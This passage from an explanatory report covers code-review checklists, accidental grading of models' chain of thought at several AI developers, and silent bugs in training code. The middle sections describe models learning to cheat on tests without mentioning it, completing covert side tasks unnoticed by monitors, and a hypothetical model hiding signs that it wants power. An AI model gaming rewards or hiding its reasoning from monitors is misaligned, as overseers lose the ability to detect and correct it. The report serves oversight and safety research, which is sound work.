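The results for the other type of error are harder to interpret. In the first program, 67 percent of the developers with the comment found this error, compared with 82 percent of those without the comment. In the second program, the figures were 59 and 64 percent. Neither difference is significant, and Spadini and colleagues conclude that the comments were helpful reminders and did not distract anyone.

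The data are too weak to support that conclusion. In both programs, developers who had a comment found the other error less often than those who didn't. The combined rates were 63 percent with a comment and 71 percent without, and a rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 11. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would have revealed a trivial effect at most, but a fall from 82 to 67 percent, if real, would matter in a safety review.

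A checklist may also affect a reviewer differently than a comment does. Twenty questions cover many kinds of error, so they could narrow the reviewer's attention less, but answering them takes time that might have been spent on the rest of the code. Until somebody measures this, reviewers can take the simple precaution of reading the code once before they open the list.

### What a question asks the reviewer to do

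These experiments got different results in large part because their comparison groups differed in which errors they already knew to look for. The security request and the comment about missing values had large effects because most reviewers would not otherwise have looked for those errors. The checklists had little effect on people who already knew what to look for. This suggests that a checklist helps mainly by reminding reviewers of kinds of error they tend to forget, and that a question about something they always check is wasted.

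It is less clear how specific the questions should be. The tailored security questions were about as specific as they could be without giving the answer away, yet they had no measurable benefit over the request alone. But at IBM, the seven questions exposed errors that had gone unnoticed after a general request to look for initialization problems. One possible reason is that a developer who knows that MD5 is weak will recognise the flaw once prompted to think about security, whereas a reviewer could find an error like the Shuttle's lock-up only by tracing a restart, as the questions required.

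The scenarios fit this explanation too, since they replaced questions with procedures, but the evidence for procedures is mixed. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite some experiments in which procedures worked better than checklists and others in which they did not, including one where reviewers preferred the checklist. They suspect that their own guided version, which told reviewers where to look and in what order, was too rigid for the larger changes.

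Making reviewers record an answer is apparently not enough either. Reviewers had to respond to every item on both the security checklists and the guided checklist, and neither produced a clear gain. A reviewer can tick "yes" or "checked" without tracing the code. None of these experiments compared ticking a box with writing down what the code does, but for evaluation code it would make sense to require a written answer. For example, the item "Does the function handle empty answers?" could be replaced with "What score does an empty answer get?", so that the reviewer has to find the score.

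Using students does not seem to have distorted the results much. Porter and Votta ran almost identical statistical tests on students and professionals, and nearly all the tests had the same outcome for both groups. Experience with reviewing and with the code itself probably matters more than whether the reviewer is a student or a professional, as the professionals who reviewed jEdit showed.

The size of the code may also matter. A reviewer can keep 160 lines of Java in mind and reread them several times. Reviewers can't do that with a large system, where an error may also appear far from its cause, so a checklist that reminds them what to trace could help more. The slightly better result on the most complex jEdit change fits this idea but is too weak to confirm it.

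*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) tested automated checks written for particular classes of error, which is close to testing a checklist but not the same. Researchers inserted 27 errors into medical manuscripts and their accompanying files. A language model with a single general prompt found 11, including only one of the five errors in generated code. The automated checks found all 27 and raised no false alarms on clean material. However, the checks covered the same classes as the inserted errors, so their perfect score is little evidence that they would catch new kinds of error.

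*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) is closer to a checklist of past mistakes, since it turns failures in verification into advice for AI models that write code. In one test, an AI auditor examined two versions of 12 small programming tasks, one correct and one with a deliberately added defect. It found all 12 defects, sometimes after retries, and accepted all 12 correct versions. But the test did not compare auditors with and without the advice.

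### Lists from a team's own errors, and authors as reviewers

None of these experiments used a list that a team had built from its own mistakes. Porter and Votta describe checklists as a way to preserve lessons from earlier inspections, but they took their questions from the lists of several organisations. The questions in the other experiments came from OWASP and Microsoft. The reviewers were also unfamiliar with the code and used the list for a few hours at most. Members of a team would know their code and might remember the incident behind each question, which could make them take it more seriously. After many reviews, they might also get bored and mark questions as done without checking the code.

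The security and jEdit experiments favored checklists in one respect, because the researchers made sure that each list had a question for every error they would count. A list of past mistakes is useful only if similar mistakes happen again, and these experiments could not measure how often a real list would have the right question.

In the security experiment, only one of the 33 developers without special instructions noticed the password in the log. This developer worked at a bank that sent its staff warning emails about sensitive data, such as card numbers, ending up in logs. The emails served much the same purpose as an entry on a list of past mistakes, and they helped the developer spot a problem in code from outside the bank. This is a single case, but it hints at what a team's own list might do.

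A fair test would use a team's checklist as it stood on a certain date. Researchers could collect the errors the team made and discovered after that date, restore the faulty code, and give it to reviewers with and without the old list. Some of the errors would match no question on the list, so the experiment would show both how often past mistakes recur and whether the list distracts reviewers from new ones.

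All the participants examined material that somebody else had written. The experiments therefore also did not measure how much independence improves a review, or whether an author with a good checklist could do as well as an outsider without one.

Some evidence suggests that reminders help authors while they are writing code. Braz and colleagues describe a study by Naiakshina and others in which 40 computer science students wrote code to store passwords. The researchers asked half of them for a secure solution. None of the 20 students who weren't asked stored the passwords securely. Of the 20 who were asked, 8 still wrote code with no security at all, so a reminder does not make a reviewer unnecessary. Braz and colleagues also cite an analysis of HackerOne, a website where outside hackers report vulnerabilities. In that analysis, hackers were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability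 if the developers had not followed OWASP's checklist. This is only a correlation, and careful developers are probably more likely to fill in checklists.

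## Reward code that read the model's reasoning

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that they had accidentally let a model's chain of thought influence its reward in training. Anthropic did so more than once, and a checklist of past mistakes is meant to prevent such repeats.

### Why developers keep the reasoning out of the reward

A model that is about to cheat on a task often writes this down in its reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call monitoring this reasoning promising, though it will miss some misbehaviour. They warn that monitorability may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

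Grading a model's reasoning is an obvious way to make that reasoning unreliable. Suppose a model must fix a program so that it passes a test, and can cheat by writing code that returns the value the test expects. Four attempts might turn out as follows, where the advantage is again the reward minus the group's average.

| Attempt | Reward if the grader can't see the reasoning | Advantage | Reward if it can | Advantage |
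|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Cheats and says so in the reasoning | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Fails the test | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |

If the grader can't read the reasoning, training rewards cheating equally whether or not the model admits it there. The model will probably cheat more, but a monitor can still detect it, and somebody can fix the test. If the grader can read the reasoning, open cheating becomes less likely, but training rewards silent cheating as much as an honest repair. The developer then reads fewer admissions and may conclude that the model has stopped cheating.

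*The Most Forbidden Technique*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz about this practice, describes OpenAI research in which models under enough pressure learned to hide their intent.

Even without such pressure, the reasoning is not a complete record. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, expresses little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate account of its reasoning. Anthropic relies on the weaker claim that a model can't make very complicated plans without writing about them. Hard tasks usually take many steps of reasoning, each building on the last, and a model does most of this in writing. It would have to work out an unwritten plan internally while producing each piece of text, which limits how complicated the plan can be. But a model that learns to disguise what it writes could get around this limit.

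### Anthropic: unclear priorities, then two technical errors

The earliest case involved Claude Opus 4 and a model that preceded it, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In a 2025 pilot report on Opus 4's sabotage risk, Anthropic disclosed that training had probably discouraged both models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. The company had no strict policy against such pressure, and its staff had miscommunicated about it. This came out only because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked questions while reviewing the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic had shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic moved away from the practice with its next models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

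The pressure mattered because the report argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Three tests supported that argument, all of which monitored the reasoning in some form. In one, SHADE-Arena, the model gets a harmless main task and a harmful side task, and has to complete the side task without a monitor noticing. With its reasoning switched on, Opus 4 could not stop mentioning the side task. The pressure had apparently not taught the model to hide such a task, although it may have had subtler effects.

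A code review would probably not have found this problem, because Anthropic had no firm rule that reward code must not see the reasoning.

Anthropic had a clearer aim by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, but a technical error still exposed some of the model's reasoning to the reward. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, puts the share of affected samples below 0.01 percent. Redwood thinks the error could still have changed the model's behaviour, since most of these samples came near the end of training. Anthropic noticed the error itself and disclosed it in the report it published with the model. Redwood argues that the company should then have changed its process so that the error could not happen again.

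In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a much larger error, found during the development of Mythos Preview. In about 8 percent of that model's reinforcement learning episodes, the reward code had access to the model's reasoning. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so it persisted through the training of at least three models. Anthropic did not consider it a significant safety risk for a model of this ability, but conceded that its errors reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

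Redwood, an outside organization, guesses that many groups at Anthropic were writing training tasks in parallel, that each could make the mistake separately, and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. This would explain why the error kept coming back.

The problem recurred, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives new estimates. They add Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the affected models, for a total of seven. The estimate for Mythos Preview is now 5.1 percent, possibly because it counts only episodes that Anthropic used for training. All the estimates are lower bounds. Anthropic admits that it previously believed it had removed almost all of the leaks, and then found more.

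### What the exposure did to Anthropic's measurements

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. One suspicious-looking result came from SHADE-Arena runs with long reasoning, where Mythos Preview completed the side task unnoticed about 3.8 percent of the time, compared with about 0 percent for earlier models. That is still rare, but it suggests the model had become better at controlling what it writes.

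Other results were more reassuring. On a second test of secret side tasks, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Opus, depending on the setting. Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. If it had been hiding information in its choice of words, the paraphrase should have destroyed some of it. But the paraphrase test covered only mathematics, where a model has little reason to hide anything.

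The rise on SHADE-Arena might also be unrelated to the error. Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessors, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reports, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. To separate the causes, Anthropic would have had to train the model again without the error, which is very expensive.

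According to Mowshowitz, by August Anthropic believed that the leaks had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview. It still saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become a less faithful account of how the model reaches its answers.

The damage can also spread to later models. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Fixing the reward code does not remove habits a model learned from such transcripts.

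### Whether the reasoning was relevant to the reward

A reader of Redwood's post objected that the 8 percent error probably had no effect. It affected tasks such as office work, where the reward should depend on whether the model completed the task. A spreadsheet, for example, can be graded on whether its numbers are right, regardless of the model's reasoning. If the reasoning didn't influence the reward, the reader argued, training put no pressure on it, and the error was sloppy but harmless.

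The reply was that the reward often comes from a model, and the reasoning it reads is likely to affect its score. Its instructions may include general rules of good behaviour, so it would mark down an attempt whose reasoning includes a plan to break them. Even a grader told to judge only the result might give a lower score after reading "I'll fake this column".

Anthropic's account at least partly supports the reply. In some cases, the reward code that received the reasoning included preference models, which score an answer by how much people would probably like it. The objection is more convincing for episodes that an ordinary program scored, though such a program can depend on the reasoning by accident. For example, if it takes the first number in the transcript as the answer and the transcript includes the reasoning, it will reward the model for mentioning the right number early in its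 reasoning. Finding out how much of the 8 percent was harmless would require checking what each piece of reward code did with the text.

Redwood doesn't think these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal relatively little in their reasoning. It suspects the models do not distinguish sharply between reasoning and answers, so training on the answers also changes the reasoning. Redwood also points out that Anthropic's case for the safety of Mythos Preview did not rely much on monitorability. The accidents would have done more damage to a safety case that depended on it.

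### OpenAI: an automated scan of past training runs

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects graded reasoning and ran it on earlier training runs, much as IBM had searched all the Shuttle's modules for one kind of error. The scan found that grader models had received the reasoning in some of the training of several released models.

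OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings, and Redwood published an assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models. The error lasted through the training and release of these models, and it might never have been found without the scan.

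OpenAI concluded that the error had probably not done much damage, mainly because seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a test score for monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the error and got the same monitorability score. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

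Redwood mostly agreed, estimating that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large effect, which had been plausible beforehand, but a small effect on the grader could still have mattered.

To see why, consider how OpenAI compared the graders. A grader that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders without the reasoning agreed when their instructions differed slightly. Suppose that such differences in wording alone change 3 percent of the scores. An extra 1 percent of changes due to the reasoning could then go unnoticed. Training runs are so long that even this could add up. Redwood supposes, as a rough guess, that the whole run covered ten trillion tokens (pieces of text). The affected part would then be

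$10^{13} \times 0.015 \times 0.01 = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$

or 1.5 billion tokens. That may well be more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability.

Redwood also describes a specific way the damage could have escaped both of OpenAI's checks. In this hypothetical case, the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power, but does so in only 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. They would make up 0.0015 percent of all episodes, or about 1 in 67,000. (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such aims and otherwise reason as before, so its monitorability score would stay the same.

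Redwood thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3 percent, that the model had learned to suppress such signs. Even if it had, its reasoning would probably still reveal any attempt to do something harmful. The developer would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad aims, which is one of the things a safety measurement should provide.

OpenAI had also run experiments in which grading different amounts of reasoning left various properties of the text unchanged. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But the experiments did not test a habit that appears only once in thousands of episodes, which could respond differently.

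Redwood independently reviewed OpenAI's analysis rather than its code, and the review improved the analysis. In the first version of its review, Redwood complained that crucial information was missing, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Some claims still rest on evidence that OpenAI has not shared, including the scale of its training, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood says the case would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI was selecting its evidence.

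The review also warns that graded reasoning is not the only threat. OpenAI, too, sometimes trains models on the output of earlier ones, and pressure on a model's answers can spread to its reasoning. Either of these could matter more than an accident that affected 1.5 percent of episodes.

### Google: a small run in which the effect was visible

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a Google training run, described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The paper cites this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

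Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any released model. Google later compared the beginning of training with the end to estimate the effect of grading reasoning. The 61 percent refers to how often words connected with cheating appeared. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26 percent more common.

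If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the figures combine like this for every 100 shortcuts at the beginning:

| | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model was cheating more, but a monitor that counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have reported a fall of about 10 percent, and one that counted suspicious words would have reported a fall of 61 percent.

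Google also had a comparable run in which the reward no longer had access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. But these were only two small runs, and the penalty directly targeted shortcuts. At Anthropic and OpenAI, graders had access to the reasoning in a small part of training and may mostly have ignored it. Google's result therefore shows that the effect is real, but gives little idea of how large it was elsewhere.

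### How many reward inputs somebody would have to read

Redwood suggests a simple check. Take 100 random episodes, print exactly what the reward code or grader received in each, and have somebody read it. If a fraction $p$ of episodes has the fault, the chance that at least one of $n$ random episodes has it is

$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$

For a fault in 8 percent of episodes and a sample of 100, this gives $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or about 99.98 percent. For a fault in 0.01 percent, it gives only about 1 percent. To find the number of episodes needed for a 95 percent chance, set $P$ to 0.95 and solve for $n$:

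$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$

Applied to the reported rates, the two formulas give:

| Model | Episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April estimate) | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview (August estimate) | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | about 200 |
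| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | about 210 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | about 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6 (August estimate) | 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| Opus 4.6 (first error) | 0.01% at most | 1% at most | 30,000 or more |

These figures assume that the sample is random across the whole of training and that the reader sees the exact input, including anything the software adds just before scoring. They also assume that the reader recognises the fault every time, but this matters less when the fault is common. If a fault affects 8 percent of inputs, a reader who overlooks half of the faulty ones would still have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one.

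Somebody also has to tell the reader that reasoning in the input is a fault. Without that instruction, a reader would probably check whether the scores look sensible and not question why the reasoning is there, like the uninstructed reviewers in the Java security experiment.

The August estimates may also combine several leaks in different places, so if the reader finds one, they have not necessarily found them all.

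Because the fault is in the code for particular tasks, reading one input from each kind of task would be better than reading all 30,000, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. If the code exposes the reasoning every time it runs, one input is enough, however rarely the task comes up. Redwood notes that checking in advance is difficult because the developer may not yet have a representative set of tasks before a large training run.

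Redwood proposes concentrating some of the checks on the most influential parts of training, such as the end, which can also make some faults easier to find. If a fault affects 0.01 percent of all episodes, all in the last hundredth of training, it affects 1 percent of the episodes there, and 300 samples from that part give a 95 percent chance of finding it.

### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood's other proposal, which needs no human reader, is to change only the reasoning in a finished episode and run the reward code again. The actions and answer stay the same, so the reward should too. If the reward changes, some part of it depends on the reasoning.

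With an ordinary program as the grader, a single difference is enough to prove the fault. A model acting as grader may give the same text a 7 one time and an 8 the next, so the test has to compare averages over many episodes. Suppose that scores for the same text vary with a standard deviation of one point on a ten-point scale. With one score for each version of $n$ episodes, the average difference has a standard error of

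$\sqrt{2/n}$

With 1,600 episodes this is about 0.035 points, small enough to detect an average shift of 0.1 points most of the time. Redwood also considers a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but shifts its score by one point in 1 percent of cases. If these shifts all go the same way, the average shift is 0.01 points, and the test needs about 160,000 episodes to detect it. Running them takes computing time rather than people's time, but the need for so many episodes explains why OpenAI had trouble ruling out small effects.

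The replacement reasoning should contain something a monitor would look for, such as a plan to fake the result. If the grader penalises only admissions of cheating, swapping one harmless passage for another won't change the score, and the test will miss the fault. Trying several kinds of admission would help, since a grader might react to some and not others.

This test can find faults that a reader might miss. For example, the software might summarise the reasoning before passing it on, or copy part of it into the answer field, where it looks like an ordinary answer. A search for the original text could then find nothing, but the reward would still change. The test doesn't detect reasoning that the reward code receives but ignores. Somebody could later replace the grader with one that reacts to it, so the developer should also check what the code receives.

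The checklist could include this test as the question "By how much does the reward change if only the reasoning changes?" A reviewer would have to answer with a number, not just a tick, and the author could run the test before asking for a review.

### What prevention would have cost

Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch such faults fairly reliably before training might have taken a couple of person-weeks. The first estimate fits the sampling check, since reading 100 inputs at two minutes each takes a little over three hours. But that assumes a fault about as common as the 8 percent that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. If all the leaks in Opus 4.6 really affected only 0.2 percent of episodes, a 95 percent chance of finding one would have required about 50 hours of reading,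 which is still little compared with the cost of training a model.

The second estimate is harder to judge, because Redwood does not know how Anthropic's training code works. Anthropic later found more leaks, which suggests that a reliable process was harder to build than it looked from outside, or that the company had not yet built one.

Webull, a site for investors, reports that Anthropic's new controls aim to bring leakage below 0.1 percent of episodes. To confirm this with 95 percent confidence by reading alone, a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 random inputs and find no reasoning in any of them. The first error in Opus 4.6 would have met this target, because it affected well under 0.1 percent of episodes.

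## Silent errors in training code

Training code can also have errors unrelated to the chain of thought. In 2019 a bug in OpenAI's code trained a language model to write the worst text it could, and the researchers noticed only after training had finished.

### A flipped sign in 2019

The model was supposed to continue a piece of text in a positive tone. People judged its continuations, and a second model learned to predict their judgements and supplied the reward. The total reward had two parts:

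$R = r - \beta K$

Here $r$ is the predicted rating, $K$ measures how far the model's writing has drifted from the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without this penalty, the model may drift into gibberish that happens to score well.

As *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) recounts, the error came from a refactor, a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged. This one flipped the sign of the reward. If it had simply reversed the whole formula, the model would have maximised $-r + \beta K$. Drifting would then have earned reward, and the text would have become incoherent. But the same error also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the arithmetic was probably

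$-(r + \beta K) = -r - \beta K$

Training still penalized the model for drifting from the original model, so it stayed fluent while it learned to write what people would rate lowest. Raters were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

The researchers were asleep during the run, so nobody stopped it. They proposed something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. With such a mechanism, anyone rating the model's text could have halted the training.

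A reviewer might have caught the error by comparing the old code with the new, but it would have been easier to run the finished reward code on one good answer and one terrible answer and see which got the higher reward. This check takes a few minutes and would make a good checklist question for any change to reward code. A single sample of the model's writing would also have revealed this error, but most silent errors in training code are harder to see.

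### An average of averages

A batch of training text is often too large to fit in memory, so the training code splits it into mini-batches, calculates how the weights should change for each one, and adds up the results before updating the model. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

In October 2024 Daniel and Michael Han (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, reported that in widely used software it did not. The software averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose that one mini-batch is long and the other short:

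| | Tokens | Average loss per token | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long mini-batch | 900 | 1.0 | 900 |
| Short mini-batch | 100 | 3.0 | 300 |

The correct loss is the total divided by the number of tokens:

$\frac{900 + 300}{900 + 100} = 1.2$

The faulty code instead computes

$\frac{1.0 + 3.0}{2} = 2.0$

Each token in the short mini-batch now has a weight of 1/200 instead of 1/1,000, while each token in the long one has a weight of 1/1,800. A token in the short mini-batch therefore counts nine times as much as one in the long mini-batch, and the model learns too much from short texts.

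The Hans trained on 16 texts at a time, first all together and then split into smaller and smaller mini-batches. The reported loss should have stayed the same, but it rose with the number of mini-batches. Some people had blamed rounding errors, but more precise arithmetic didn't help. When the Hans removed the division, the loss curves matched, which showed that the denominator was at fault.

(They also offer a proof that the faulty loss is always too high. It assumes that every text has the same total loss, and without that assumption the error can go either way. If the two losses per token in the example were swapped, the correct figure would be 2.8 and the faulty one would still be 2.0.)

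Another developer had noticed the problem in 2021, but it remained for three more years, partly because the shortcut had once been correct. According to *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026), the code came from pretraining, the first stage of training, where developers pack texts together so that every mini-batch has the same number of tokens. With equal token counts, an average of the mini-batch averages is exactly right. The error appeared when people reused the code for fine-tuning, where answers differ in length.

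The Hans and Hugging Face corrected the fault in Hugging Face's popular training library within days, but a programmer can still recreate it. The library's *Transformers documentation* tells people who write their own loss function to include the total number of prediction targets. If they leave it out, the library divides the loss by the number of mini-batches. The question "What does the code divide the loss by?" therefore still belongs on a checklist.

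### Research results that depended on the error

Limozin and colleagues found in 2026 that two other training programs, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, still had the averaging error. They also found a worse error in DeepSpeed, a library that many training programs use. To save memory on the graphics chips (GPUs), DeepSpeed can move the optimizer, which applies the update, to the computer's main processor. Since September 2024, this feature had copied over only the results of the first mini-batch. With four mini-batches, DeepSpeed calculated the results of the other three correctly but left them out of the update.

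The fix was to move one line so that it ran after every mini-batch. The Shuttle's questions about multi-pass code dealt with interruptions and restarts, so they don't quite cover this error. But a reviewer who traced the second pass as carefully as the first would probably have found it.

Limozin and colleagues measured the effect by training a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to mathematics problems and averaging its scores on six benchmarks.

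| Training software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both errors | 48.3 |
| Averaging error fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed error fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| A separately written program, verl | 53.8 |

Several papers had claimed that mixing this kind of training with reinforcement learning works better than doing one after the other. Some of their comparison models were trained with the faulty software, while the new methods ran on software without the DeepSpeed error. With correct code, the ordinary two-stage method scored 57.0 on a set of mathematics benchmarks, and the best of the new methods scored 53.2. The two errors did not account for all of the new methods' reported advantage, since at least one paper had also used poor training settings for its comparison.

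Some of the same papers used simpler instructions for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, reporting that it could not follow the full ones. Limozin and colleagues had no such trouble after training it properly, so the earlier researchers had probably mistaken a software fault for a limit of the model. The same mistake could spoil a safety measurement. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to find out how dangerous its abilities could become, and faulty training code would make the model look less capable than it is.

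The separately written program helped confirm these errors, because its scores and losses matched OpenRLHF's only after both fixes. This is also an independent check, but it uses a second implementation instead of code review's second reader.

### How rules from healthy runs catch errors

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines 88 silent errors with known causes to find out where such errors occur. Seventy came from resolved bug reports, found by searching for words such as "silent" and "correctness", and the rest came from forums and industrial reports. About 32 percent of the errors were in the user's own code and another 32 percent were in the training framework. The others were in mathematical operations, hardware, compilers and other places.

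This limits what a company can achieve by reviewing its own code. Its reviewers would usually not read the framework, let alone the compiler.

One of the 88 errors affected BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Most of its layers were split across GPUs, but some small layers had a full copy on each. A bug in DeepSpeed limited the size of updates to these layers on the first GPU only, so the copies slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem after ten days only because they were investigating another one. Repairing the damage took another nine days.

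Jiang and colleagues built a tool, TrainCheck, that looks for such errors while a model trains. It first runs programs that are known to work, such as official examples, and records their function calls and the changes to the model. It then fills in general templates, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this call always changes the weights", to produce candidate rules. It keeps a candidate only if it can find a condition that separates the cases where the rule held from those where it failed.

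For BLOOM, TrainCheck learned from a run on two GPUs that copies of a layer on different GPUs must be equal unless the layer is split. It then detected a reproduction of the error one step after the faulty code first took effect.

In a test on 20 reproduced errors, TrainCheck caught 18, all within one training step. Methods that monitored the loss and accuracy caught two, both cases where the model had stopped learning entirely. Tools that checked the dimensions of the data caught one. TrainCheck missed an error that ended training too early and another that corrupted the saved copy of a model, because it doesn't track the variables involved. It also helped find six previously undiagnosed errors.

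TrainCheck's templates came from studying past errors, so it is partly an automated checklist of past mistakes. It also did well on errors from outside the original collection, which made up 14 of the 20 test errors. But people had already noticed and explained all 20, and the errors that nobody notices may be of other kinds. TrainCheck would probably have missed OpenAI's flipped sign, because its rules don't specify which answers deserve a high reward.

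### Amazon's growing set of checks

A newer system at Amazon, described in *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adds a check after each error it diagnoses. The researchers used it in September and October 2026 on five newly released models and three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

| What found the problem first | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing data, saved models and updates with a trusted reference | 26 | 23 |
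| Comparing one training step with a trusted reference | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |
| Running the training and watching for trouble | 21 | 1 |

At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed the checks for stable training. In one case, the software left the end of each reply out of the loss, so the model did not learn to stop. In another, it swapped the rows and columns of certain matrices while loading a model. The matrices were square, so their dimensions still looked right. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it then fell and the run passed.

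An AI agent found the swapped matrices by reading the code. Code reading found only four problems, but the agent was reading to set up the other checks and had not been asked for a full review, so the count is weak evidence of how useful code reading is. A reviewer could also have caught the swapped matrices by writing down the expected loss at the first step before looking at the actual loss.

In Plumbline, the code under test must never produce the reference that a check compares it with. This serves the same purpose as the aviation rule that separates the programmer from the author of the tests. Amazon also uses seeded errors. A check that has to tolerate small differences places a known fault in a copy of its input and passes only if it detects the fault.

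After each diagnosis, the agent proposes the check that would catch the problem again with the fewest resources, and a human decides whether to add it. This is close to IBM's procedure for the Shuttle, except that the new entry is a program instead of a question, so nobody can tick it off without doing the check. But it needs a trusted reference. One of the five models had no reference implementation yet, so comparing training steps could not show whether its layers were correct.

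Of the 61 problems, 27 were in software the frameworks depend on. This agrees with TrainCheck's finding that many errors are outside the code a team writes itself. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 resolved bugs in three frameworks and found that 48 percent were fixed by changing ten lines or fewer. A short fix may still be hard to find, and Yu and colleagues name the gap between symptom and cause as one of the main difficulties.

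### Errors that leave the model intact but not the record

In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) directly tested how well people can spot errors from training results. They trained small models to control simulated machines, such as a pendulum and a robot arm. The simulator and the training code ran as separate programs, and the researchers deliberately introduced errors into the data that passed between them. For example, they replaced a reward with zero or with the reward from the previous step.

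Unless every value was wrong, requiring a minimum improvement in the learning curve caught at most one faulty run in ten. Comparing runs with ten healthy ones caught at most 21 percent. Testing the finished models also helped little, because 723 of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both checks produced models that scored within or above the normal range for healthy runs.

In these experiments, most errors did little harm to the model's performance, but errors in the reward also made the training log wrong. When the researchers set every reward to zero in the pendulum task, the log showed a score of 0, the best possible, although the models actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. Safety measurements are records too, so they can be wrong even if the model is fine.

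In one method, each program kept its own record of every step, and the researchers compared the two records. This caught every error that crossed the boundary in all 585 runs where they used it, and it added about 3 percent to the training time on the pendulum task. The errors were by definition differences between the two records, which makes the perfect score less impressive. If the simulator had calculated the reward with the wrong sign, both records would have contained the same wrong number. The tasks were also much simpler than training a language model.

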